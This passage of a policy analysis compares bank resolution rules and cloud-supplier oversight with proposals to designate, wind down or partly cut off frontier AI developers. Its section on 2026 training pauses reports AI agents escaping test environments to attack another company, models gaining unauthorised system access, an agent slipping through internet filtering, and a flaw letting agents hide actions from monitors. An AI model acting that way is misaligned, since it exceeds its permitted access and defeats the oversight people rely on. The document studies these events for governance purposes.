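One way to measure the expectation of a rescue is to compare what big banks pay to borrow with what they would pay if lenders expected no help. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that this difference was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. Such estimates vary a lot because big banks may also borrow cheaply for other reasons, such as having bonds that are easier to trade.

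In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, used 42 statistical models to compare the borrowing costs of larger and smaller banks of similar risk. In all 42, larger banks had borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they had paid more than smaller banks from 2011 to 2013, but most of the models also predicted that the larger banks' advantage would return if credit risk rose to its 2008 level. Borrowing costs in calm years may therefore be a poor guide to whether lenders would expect a rescue in a crisis.

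The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation of the too-big-to-fail reforms found that large banks had more capital and were easier to wind down, and that the benefits to society outweighed the costs. Large banks' borrowing advantage had fallen more in countries that had gone further with the reforms, but it had not disappeared. Governments were still supporting some failing smaller banks. No bank on the global list had yet failed under the new rules, so nobody knew whether a government would follow a resolution plan if one did.

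### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse was the first real test of the rules for banks too important to fail. It had gone through years of scandals and losses, and customers had been withdrawing money since autumn 2022. It still held the capital that regulators required to absorb losses, but its immediate danger was running out of cash.

The Swiss authorities had a plan ready for a bail-in of Credit Suisse, which would have wiped out the shareholders and used about 73 billion francs of bonds to absorb losses and provide new capital. Instead, on 19 March 2023, they arranged for UBS, its larger rival, to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans.

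The losses fell unevenly. Shareholders got less than half of the previous Friday's share price. The authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of the riskiest bonds, but a Swiss court ruled in 2025 that this was unlawful, and the regulator appealed. Investors who held the other 57 billion francs of bail-in bonds lost nothing, even though the plan relied on them to take losses.

Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter later said that following the plan would have been legal but would have caused considerable economic damage. Several American banks had failed that month, so officials feared that imposing losses on more bondholders would spread the panic. They were also unsure whether customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse, and they had a willing buyer.

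The FSB reviewed the case later that year and concluded that its framework was sound, but found practical obstacles, including doubts about how American securities law would apply if the authorities turned bonds held by American investors into shares. Lawyers could have dealt with much of this in advance. The fear of contagion is harder to remove, because it is greatest when several banks are in trouble at once.

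The rescue cost Swiss taxpayers nothing in the end, because UBS paid fees for the guarantees and gave them up that August. But the rescue gives lenders to other big banks some reason to doubt that they will have to take losses. It also removed a competitor, which makes UBS harder to replace.

The list of important banks may also leave out a bank whose failure prompts the government to step in. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, was not on the list. When it failed nine days before the Credit Suisse deal, the US government protected all its depositors, including those with balances far above the insurance limit.

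### Cloud firms that banks depend on

Banks increasingly run their systems on other companies' computers, so an outage at one cloud firm can disrupt many banks at once. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, this happened in October 2025, the month of the Amazon outage described earlier.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms and the technology companies that supply them. It requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. Their list of 19, published on 18 November 2025, includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud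 and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. One of the three authorities oversees each listed supplier as its Lead Overseer.

The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties, but was slower to use it. The rules took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury named no companies for 18 months. HM Treasury (2024) had said it expected to take about six months to decide on each recommendation from regulators, so the regime is ill-suited to a sudden emergency.

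In July 2026 the Treasury designated subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. By 17 November it had added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the UK's nine designated firms or the EU's 19, although a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026.

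| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Lead Overseers can demand documents and visit premises. | Regulators can demand information, investigate and require tests. |
| Order | Lead Overseers recommend changes. They can fine suppliers that withhold information, obstruct inspections or fail to report on remedies. | Regulators can make binding rules and direct a supplier to act or stop acting in a certain way. |
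| Forbid | National regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or end their use of a supplier. | Regulators can restrict a supplier that breaks the rules, or bar it from serving financial firms. |
| Exit plans | Financial firms must test their plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions. | Financial firms must plan for leaving important suppliers, and critical suppliers must plan for an orderly end to their services. |

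The EU can fine a supplier up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it refuses to comply, for up to six months. A company with revenue of $100 billion a year could owe about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million in total. These fines are a strong incentive to hand over documents, but a supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The authorities' main response is then to publicise the refusal and act through the supplier's customers.

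The UK's regulators have more direct powers. Critical suppliers must follow six broad principles and more detailed rules on testing and incident reporting, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. But the powers cover only the resilience of services to financial firms, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation does not authorise the company. The powers would not help regulators stop Amazon from withdrawing chips from an AI developer unless that also threatened Amazon's services to banks.

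A cloud firm's location also limits what regulators can do. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU authorities would have over American cloud firms, even though some of their European subsidiaries are on the list. A regional subsidiary can answer questions and sign contracts, but its American parent must obey American law and may control the software the subsidiary needs.

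The power to ban a supplier has the same weakness as other threats that would hurt whoever carries them out. If regulators ordered every bank to leave Amazon's cloud, they could cause the disruption that the rules are meant to prevent. They could more credibly threaten to ban a small supplier that has several competitors, or to stop banks from putting new work on Amazon's systems while leaving existing services alone.

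### What an exit plan can achieve

Under DORA, a financial firm that relies on a technology supplier for a critical function must identify alternatives and work out how to move its data and services safely. Its contract must also require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. EU rules published in September 2026 keep a similar duty for non-technology services, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*.

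A transition period helps when a bank chooses to leave a supplier or the supplier gives notice, but it helps much less when the supplier's systems have failed or a government has forbidden the supplier to continue. A bank prepared for those cases would already have a working copy of its service elsewhere. Form3, a payments company on the UK list, says it runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one has problems, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

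An exit plan that is sensible for one bank can also fail when many banks carry out similar plans at once. Suppose three cloud firms serve 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the market, and every customer of the largest plans to move to one of the others. If the largest stopped, the other two would need to increase their combined capacity by two-thirds almost immediately. Regulators can see this problem in the registers of contracts, but no bank can solve it through its own exit plan.

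### Preparing for failure and keeping a service running

Bank rules are meant to let a firm fail while its important services survive. The owners and bondholders can lose their money, and a new owner can run the payment system. Cloud rules are mostly meant to keep the existing company's service working. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* quotes the EU authorities describing their aim as "the sound management of ICT risk" (ICT is information and communications technology).

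Neither cloud regime requires Amazon to hold extra capital or issue debt that authorities can convert into shares, and neither has a plan for a new operator to take over its data centres. These omissions make sense because Amazon is very profitable and more likely to suffer a technical fault than to go bankrupt. The UK's requirement that suppliers plan for an orderly end to their services comes closest to a resolution plan, but it covers ending a service to customers, not transferring a failed company.

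The two approaches also affect a government's threats differently. A working resolution plan makes it less damaging for the state to let a bank close, so a threat to refuse a rescue becomes more credible. Making a cloud firm's service more reliable does not reduce the damage from losing the firm, and may encourage customers to depend on it more. Of the measures in the cloud rules, tested exit plans do most to make a supplier easier to replace, but officials may set aside even a well-prepared plan, as they did with Credit Suisse.

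## Applying systemic-importance rules to frontier AI developers

Bank regulators judge a bank's systemic importance by the damage its failure would do. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean the harm a powerful model could do while in use. A developer can therefore fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules even if no one has planned for what its customers would do if it stopped operating.

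### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) explains that this risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

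The European Commission can also designate a model after weighing other criteria. One is reach, which Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes to be high when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This comes closer to measuring dependence, but it doesn't account for whether those users could switch. The threshold would include a model that 50,000 firms use to tidy up emails but exclude one that 200 hospitals need to run their wards.

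EU financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk probably doesn't cover a developer's sudden shutdown, because the harm would come from losing the model rather than from any dangerous ability. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in which a model can drop out of the Act's systemic-risk category when newer ones overtake it, even though people use it as before. The older model may matter more to a regulator worried about a sudden shutdown, because customers have had longer to build their work around it.

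The developer of a model in this category must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a guide to that part of the Act. The Commission's *Article 93* covers the stronger power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

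This power lets the EU ban a product, but it doesn't require the developer to plan for its own closure or help customers find a substitute. The EU can therefore threaten to withdraw a model without having reduced the harm that withdrawal would do to Europe. The enforcement team also has only 36 people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

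### What financial regulators have done

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence to support decisions on possible designations (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, April 2026). Neither the UK's list nor the EU's yet includes OpenAI or Anthropic.

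These rules may still affect AI developers indirectly, because many banks get their models through a cloud firm. Regulators can ask Amazon how it would keep a bank's systems running if Claude became unavailable, but they have no similar power over Anthropic.

The Treasury may not yet know enough to designate a developer. More than 75 per cent of UK financial firms use AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, but that figure doesn't show whose models they use or whether anything important would stop without them. The Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, which could help answer both questions.

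### Proposals to designate AI developers

The most detailed proposal is New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, an undated plan for an American law that uses figures from late 2025. A council of regulators would designate "Systemically Important Technology Institutions", judging each firm by four things:

- whether healthcare, energy, finance or government depends on its services
- whether customers have a ready alternative
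- how closely it is tied into the financial system
- its size

If a designated firm were failing, a new agency modelled on the one that handles failed American banks would take it over, remove its managers and keep its services running. Shareholders would lose their entire investment. A failed AI developer would become a public research institute, and a failed cloud firm would become a public utility. Taxes on advanced chips and large training runs would pay for this, along with premiums from designated firms.

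*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a "Systemically Important AI Institution" tier for developers whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI industry. These developers would face the strictest rules on testing, audits and security, and the rules would tighten when AI progress sped up. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. Its equivalent of a bank's resolution plan is a plan for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model.

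One of Mehta's measures, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, is

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R each range from 0 to 1. If two models have equal training computing and autonomy, one with a reach of 0.8 scores eight times as high as one with a reach of 0.1. Wide reach would also make a model more disruptive to switch off, so a high score can be a reason both to stop a model and to hesitate before doing so.

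*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the rules for global banks and briefly suggests that society might impose heavier obligations on AI companies as their systemic importance grows.

Other plans borrow from finance without designating any developer as systemically important. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, similar to the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all proposed bodies that could limit access to systems they judged too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). These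 plans mainly concern whether a model is safe to release.

### A trial score for an invented developer

None of these proposals scores a developer the way the Basel Committee scores a bank. The illustrative score below is adapted from the bank rules and uses invented figures.

Basel's scoring method doesn't transfer well to frontier AI developers, because it measures each bank's share of a large sample. If there were only five developers, their shares would average 20 per cent, or 2,000 basis points, far above the Basel threshold of 130. Their scores would also stay the same if the economy's dependence on AI tripled. The trial score therefore measures developers against something other than their rivals in four of its five categories.

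| Category | What it measures | Invented figure | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Share of business spending on frontier models | 30% | Payments by some firms |
| Critical services | Share of hospitals, banks and utilities that would lose an essential service within a day | 10% | None |
| Substitutability | Share of the developer's value that customers could not replace within a month | 40% | A few surveys about switching |
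| Supplier exposure | Share of its main suppliers' backlog | 25% | Incomplete company filings |
| Cross-border use | Share of its revenue from abroad | 45% | Company filings, where they exist |
| Average | | 30% | |

The two categories that matter most for a cutoff, critical services and substitutability, have the worst data. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent for critical services and from 10 to 80 per cent for substitutability, the average across all categories could be anywhere from 22 to 44 per cent. A regulator who designated every developer above 30 per cent could not tell whether this one qualified.

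Averaging also obscures how the categories combine. In the table, 10 per cent of essential services depend on the developer, and customers cannot quickly replace 40 per cent of what it provides. The product of these figures is 4 per cent. If they were 40 and 80 per cent, the product would be 32 per cent and a sudden stop might do about eight times as much damage, but the average would rise only from 30 to 44 per cent. Multiplying the two figures is closer to the earlier model of a threat, in which the sender loses only the value it cannot replace.

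Collecting the missing data would take years. Regulators would have to trace contracts through the cloud firms, which sold almost half of Anthropic's services in the first half of 2026. Customers would have to test what stops working without a particular model. Mehta concedes that banking needed decades of reporting before anyone could measure how closely banks were connected, and that no equivalent measurements exist yet for AI.

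Developers might also game the score. Banks have long chosen favourable assumptions when calculating how risky their assets are. The latest Basel rules limit this by requiring a bank's figure to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard method. If a bank's own model gave risk-weighted assets of €50 billion and the standard method gave €100 billion, the bank would have to use €72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers publish both their own estimate and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap.

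### Winding down a developer while its services continue

A resolution plan for an AI developer would have to keep customers' services running while stopping the work officials feared. New Consensus provides for a receiver, orders against deleting model weights (the numbers that training produces) and escrow for code. The table adds measures adapted from the bank rules.

| Measure | Who would operate it | What fails if officials distrust the model |
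|---|---|---|
| Keep a vetted older model running | The cloud firms that already host it | The older model may have the same fault |
| Transfer customers | Rival developers and cloud firms | Rivals' models may share the fault |
| Place the weights with a custodian | A national laboratory or another body with no products to sell | The stored copy is itself dangerous |
| Appoint an administrator | A public agency or someone a court appoints | The staff who know the model best may be under suspicion too |

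An older model is the quickest substitute for a withdrawn one, because customers have often used it before. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. But if researchers found that a new model had learned to deceive its testers, they would have to ask whether older models trained in similar ways had learned to do the same. Testing the older model in advance would help only if the tests could detect the deception.

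The older model would also need chips. Because most of Anthropic's computing goes to training and research, an administrator might be able to keep the service running with roughly a quarter of the capacity, but suppliers would have to keep providing that much. Bank rules temporarily stop a failing bank's trading partners from cancelling contracts just because authorities have stepped in, and chip and cloud contracts would need a similar clause.

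**Transferring customers** takes all of the suspect developer's models out of use, so it is the best measure when officials distrust all of them. If the developer had 30 per cent of the market, its rivals would have to increase their capacity by about 43 per cent to serve all its customers. They could use the developer's idle chips, but would need time to adapt their software. The transfer would not help if the rivals' models had the same weakness. Mehta lists several ways models could come to share a weakness, including common training data and software, and proposes that a coordinator watch for attacks that work against models from more than one developer.

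A custodian would protect the weights from theft, sale or deletion. New Consensus worries that creditors could sell them to a foreign adversary in a bankruptcy, and would let its proposed agency override the company's own "kill switches" to prevent deletion. That power makes sense when a company is bankrupt and its model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the same power could stop staff from deleting it when they should, and it conflicts with Mehta's plans for emergency shutdown. A law could resolve the conflict by letting the custodian keep one copy offline as evidence and requiring a safety body's consent before anyone ran it.

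An administrator who took over an AI developer would have a harder job than the officials who take over banks. American regulators typically close a bank on Friday and reopen it under new control on Monday, which they can do because bank accounts work much the same way everywhere. An AI service depends on a few engineers who could find other jobs within days. New Consensus would forbid mass layoffs and allow competitive pay, but the engineers could still resign. If they had used the suspect model to run the company's own systems, the administrator would also have to remove it from those.

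New Consensus' plan also falls short here because it takes effect only when a company is failing. A developer that frightens the government may have ample cash and credit, as Anthropic does. New Consensus defends wiping out shareholders by arguing that their shares would already be worthless, which wouldn't be true of a profitable or well-funded company. A government would need a separate law to take over a solvent developer because it was dangerous, and courts would probably scrutinise that law closely.

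### Whether a plan would make a cutoff more credible

In the original example, a six-month cutoff cost the sender $20 billion, because substitutes replaced 60 per cent of the value of a project worth $100 billion a year. If a prepared wind-down raised that share to 85 per cent, the cost would fall to $7.5 billion. On these figures, planning restores a great deal of leverage, because with an even chance that the cutoff worked, the sender would act if the harm averted exceeded $15 billion, instead of $40 billion.

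Several things could reduce the gain.

| Situation | Cost to the sender | Chance of success | Harm averted must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | $20 billion | 50% | $40 billion |
| The plan works | $7.5 billion | 50% | $15 billion |
| A one-in-four chance that the older model is unusable | $10.6 billion on average | 50% | $21 billion |
| Customers rely on the developer twice as much | $15 billion | 50% | $30 billion |
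| The wind-down keeps the project largely intact | $7.5 billion | 20% | $37.5 billion |

A plan might lead customers to rely on the developer more, much as a flood wall leads people to build more houses behind it. The last row is more troubling because a plan that keeps the staff, weights and chips together protects customers well but may leave the project able to resume the dangerous work.

Officials might also not use the plan. Zhang (2026) observes that American banks, lawyers and regulators spent a lot of time on living wills and a new liquidation procedure after 2010, yet nobody seemed to use either during the panic that began with Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. That bank was much smaller than the banks the reforms were mainly meant for, so its case is weak evidence. Credit Suisse is stronger evidence, because the Swiss authorities had a plan ready for it and chose not to use it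 that same month.

A plan should therefore help most when the problem is one new model or the company's management, and an older model is still trustworthy. It should help much less when officials distrust everything the developer has made, which is when they would most want to stop it. Rehearsals would show which parts of the plan work. Mehta proposes exercises that measure how quickly officials respond to an invented emergency, and customers could also practice using the fallback model for a day.

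### Rescues, fewer rivals and a duty to keep the service running

Designation could make investors expect a rescue. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that AI developers have a strategic interest in exploiting the prospect of being too big to fail, and an official list would give them evidence to cite. The expectation of a rescue would also weaken threats to cut off their supplies. In the earlier example, a project that would lose $30 billion from a cutoff would give up something worth $10 billion to avoid one if it thought the cutoff likely enough. If its owners expected a rescue to save them $22 billion, they would lose only $8 billion, so they would refuse to give up the $10 billion even if the cutoff were certain.

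New Consensus proposes to prevent this by wiping out a failed developer's shareholders. But the agency in its plan would take over the developer's senior debts, so lenders might still expect the state to repay them and charge too little interest. The plan would discipline lenders more if they also had to take losses, as holders of bail-in bonds are supposed to.

The rules could also reduce the number of rivals. If preparing and testing a wind-down plan costs $100 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in sales and 20 per cent for one with $500 million. Mehta acknowledges that only large developers might be able to afford compliance, and proposes scaling the requirements to each developer's capability and reach. That would protect small firms, but a developer close to the threshold for stricter requirements would have a reason to stop growing.

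Winding down a failed developer by transferring its customers to its biggest rival would leave fewer substitutes if another developer had to be cut off. The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS reduced the substitutes in Swiss banking in the same way. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. Converting the failed developer into a public institute, as New Consensus proposes, would avoid this concentration if the institute could keep its models competitive. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models might also limit it.

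A regulator with a duty to keep the service running could also come to oppose a cutoff. New Consensus says that designated firms provide infrastructure that society cannot allow to "die". If a law adopted this position, a developer could cite it in court against an order to stop, and the regulator's staff might see any interruption as their own failure. The law would have to state that the duty is to customers and their services, and that it gives way when an authorised body finds the model too dangerous to run.

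Mehta warns that a regulator could also use the status to retaliate against developers that fall out of political favour, and recommends letting courts review designations and making the law expire unless legislators renew it. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes such retaliation a serious concern. In Judge Lin's view, the government had already retaliated against the company under existing laws, although the appeals court disagreed.

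### Do developers want the status?

Some critics suspect that AI companies seek closer ties with the state to protect themselves. An opinion piece from Blaze Media (2026) argued that a public stake in OpenAI would make the company permanent and leave taxpayers backing another too-big-to-fail firm. Some also suspect that a developer would accept federal supervision in exchange for protection from lawsuits or stricter state laws.

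There is some evidence that developers want such an exchange. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that the federal government consider giving AI companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily provided access to their models (Insurance Journal, 2025). But relief from state rules is not immunity from lawsuits, and OpenAI did not ask to be designated a systemically important firm. It has since called for mandatory national rules and, according to The Next Web, is backing some state bills in California.

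Whether developers would want the status depends on its terms. Under New Consensus' plan, designated companies would pay levies. If one failed, its shareholders would lose everything and the government could reclaim five years of executives' bonuses. Few companies would lobby for that, but they would have much more reason to seek a version that shielded them from lawsuits, promised public help in a crisis and left their owners in place. Such a version would also weaken developers' usual reasons for caution, because they would pay less for any harm their models did.

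## Partial cutoffs, compensation and joint action among suppliers

A wind-down plan reduces the losses from stopping an AI project altogether. A supplier or government can also reduce its own losses through a partial cutoff, in which it withholds some supplies or forbids some uses, such as new training runs, but leaves existing services running. Customers and governments now get most of their benefit from models that already exist, while much of the feared danger lies in models that a developer is still training or uses only internally.

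### What a ban on training would cost

In the original example, a six-month cutoff of a project worth $100 billion a year cost the sender $20 billion. If a ban on training interrupted only 10 per cent of the project's value at first, because customers kept the models they had, the cost would fall to $2 billion. Even if the ban had only a 30 per cent chance of averting the harm, the threat would be credible once that harm exceeded about $6.7 billion, compared with $40 billion for the full cutoff.

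The saving shrinks as the existing models fall behind. If the ban lasted two years and interrupted 40 per cent of the value on average, it would cost $32 billion.

A partial cutoff would save a supplier much less than it would save a government. Training, research and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing budget, so a cloud firm that withheld computing for those uses would still lose about two-thirds of its sales to Anthropic.

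The loss would be divided differently if a government ordered Anthropic to stop training. The big cloud providers would probably still be paid under their take-or-pay contracts with Anthropic, unless the contracts excuse payment when the law forbids using the capacity. Anthropic could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips to serve customers who had been waiting for capacity.

A milder threat also puts less pressure on the project to comply. Suppose complying would cost the project $10 billion, a full cutoff $30 billion, and a ban on training $15 billion. The project would yield to the threat of a full cutoff if it put the chance of one above one in three, but it would yield to the threat of a ban only if it put the chance above two in three. However, it should think a ban more likely than a full cutoff, because the sender would lose so little by imposing one.

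### Three pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026 while continuing to serve customers. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests.

Most of what the companies stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer gives a model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well.

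| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | RL on new models meant for release, the largest planned RL run, and some research inference | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and some security tests | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Service to customers | Apparently, service to customers |
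| How long | Two weeks for RL on models meant for release; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Several weeks; some environments were still paused on 31 August | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Reported cost | "Great cost and delays", with no sum | None given | None given |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) give the details of the first pause. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI had used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the hack, which is separate from the cost of the pause. OpenAI also expects its new monitoring to use about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it covers, which is an ongoing expense.

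Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the second pause. The company's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the quarter that included it, which fits the idea that stopping training barely affects current sales, although losing weeks of training would affect the next model.

The September pause began when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run on 20 September and later extended the halt to its other most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days seem to start when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider halt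 was probably shorter. OpenAI announced on 23 October that the pause was over, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop much of its frontier training for a few weeks and keep its products running. They are much weaker evidence about a restriction imposed from outside, because the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, could see inside their own systems, and still received their supplies.

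### Research without training runs

OpenAI did not base its own pauses on the distinction between training and inference. Immediately after the July attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The September pause also covered inference with tools. A ban on training alone would not have addressed this danger, because an agent can attack another company during inference.

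A sender might do better to separate a developer's internal work from its service to customers, but that distinction is also becoming harder to make. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. By that measure, which is OpenAI's own, agents could do 18 months' worth of human research during a six-month ban on training. Some of their ideas would need new training runs to test, but the developer could have them ready when the ban ended.

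GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a sender allowed a developer only to serve customers, the developer could ask a friendly company to buy access to such a model and use it for the forbidden research.

The same chips can do both training and inference. Reinforcement learning makes it harder for a cloud firm to tell the two apart, because much of the computing in this kind of training goes into generating the model's attempts, which is inference.

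Developers sometimes miss what their own systems are doing, and an outside inspector with less access would probably miss more. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on its models' written reasoning in some runs, which it tries hard to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

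### When another supplier fills the order

A supplier that restricts training faces the same problem as one that stops all deliveries, because the project may buy the missing computing elsewhere. Suppose suppliers A and B each earn $4 billion a year in profit from the project. A supplier that withholds its chips can rent them to others for a profit of $1 billion. If only one withholds, the other takes over its order and earns $7 billion. If both withhold, they prevent an accident that would have cost each of them $4 billion. Including the $1 billion in rental profit, each is then $5 billion better off than if it had no business and the accident happened.

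| | B supplies | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A supplies | A gets $4 billion, B gets $4 billion | A gets $7 billion, B gets $1 billion |
| A withholds | A gets $1 billion, B gets $7 billion | A gets $5 billion, B gets $5 billion |

If B supplies, A earns $4 billion by supplying and $1 billion by withholding. If B withholds, A earns $7 billion by supplying and $5 billion by withholding. A therefore supplies regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns $4 billion, though both would prefer the $5 billion they would each have earned if both had withheld.

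Developers describe their own situation similarly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous development, it argued that one developer stopping while others went ahead could produce "a world that is less safe", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic and OpenAI have each paused alone since then, but only for weeks, so their rivals had little time to benefit.

The table uses a high figure, $4 billion, for what an accident would cost each supplier. If the cost were only $1 billion each, they would get $2 billion by withholding together, less than the $4 billion they get by supplying. An agreement between them would then be pointless, and only someone who cared about the harm to everyone else would want a cutoff.

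A shortage of chips reduces the problem, because B may have no spare capacity with which to fill A's order.

A chokepoint supplier avoids the problem because it has no rival to take the order. It can withhold supplies whenever that is better for it than selling. But TSMC, the best candidate for such a supplier, would struggle to cut off only one AI developer.

A binding government order can change the result even with many suppliers. If the government imposed a fine of more than $3 billion on any supplier that kept delivering, each supplier would do better to withhold, regardless of what the other did. With a $4 billion fine, a supplier would get $1 billion from withholding and nothing from delivering if the other delivered. If the other withheld, it would get $5 billion from withholding and $3 billion from delivering. The order would fail if a third supplier abroad could take the business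 without paying the fine.

Suppliers might also cooperate without an order if they expected to deal with the project for years. One that sold to the project anyway would gain $2 billion in the first year, then lose $1 billion in each later year once the other retaliated. But each would need to know whether the other was complying, and a project can hide purchases by renting through an intermediary.

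Such an agreement could also be illegal, because American antitrust law limits when competitors can jointly refuse to deal with a customer. Courts are most suspicious when the group controls something the customer needs to compete. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding to protect the public. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" among developers, but suppliers would need a lawful mechanism too.

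### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act offers one way around the antitrust problem. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence. The government used this provision during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing firms coordinate medical supplies.

The Act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials and services. In a shortage, he could in principle use these powers to divert chips from one developer. There is no public record of a president doing so with AI chips, and a developer could argue in court that Congress meant the powers for securing supplies, not for stopping a company's research.

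President Biden used the Act for AI computing in 2023, but only to collect information. His order made developers report their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Since 2022, export controls have restricted sales of AI chips abroad, but they do not give officials a general power to stop one American company from supplying another. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud firms to identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs, but that rule relied on emergency powers over foreign transactions.

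The energy secretary can issue emergency orders about electricity under the Federal Power Act, and has mostly used them to keep power plants running. Congress wrote this authority for shortages, so it is poorly suited to a dispute over a developer's conduct. If a president acted without clear legal authority, the courts could intervene, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it stopped Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

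The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Being able to throttle a model would make partial restrictions easier. But Trump has shown little interest in using such powers. Asked about AI dangers in September, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

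### Paying suppliers and customers for their losses

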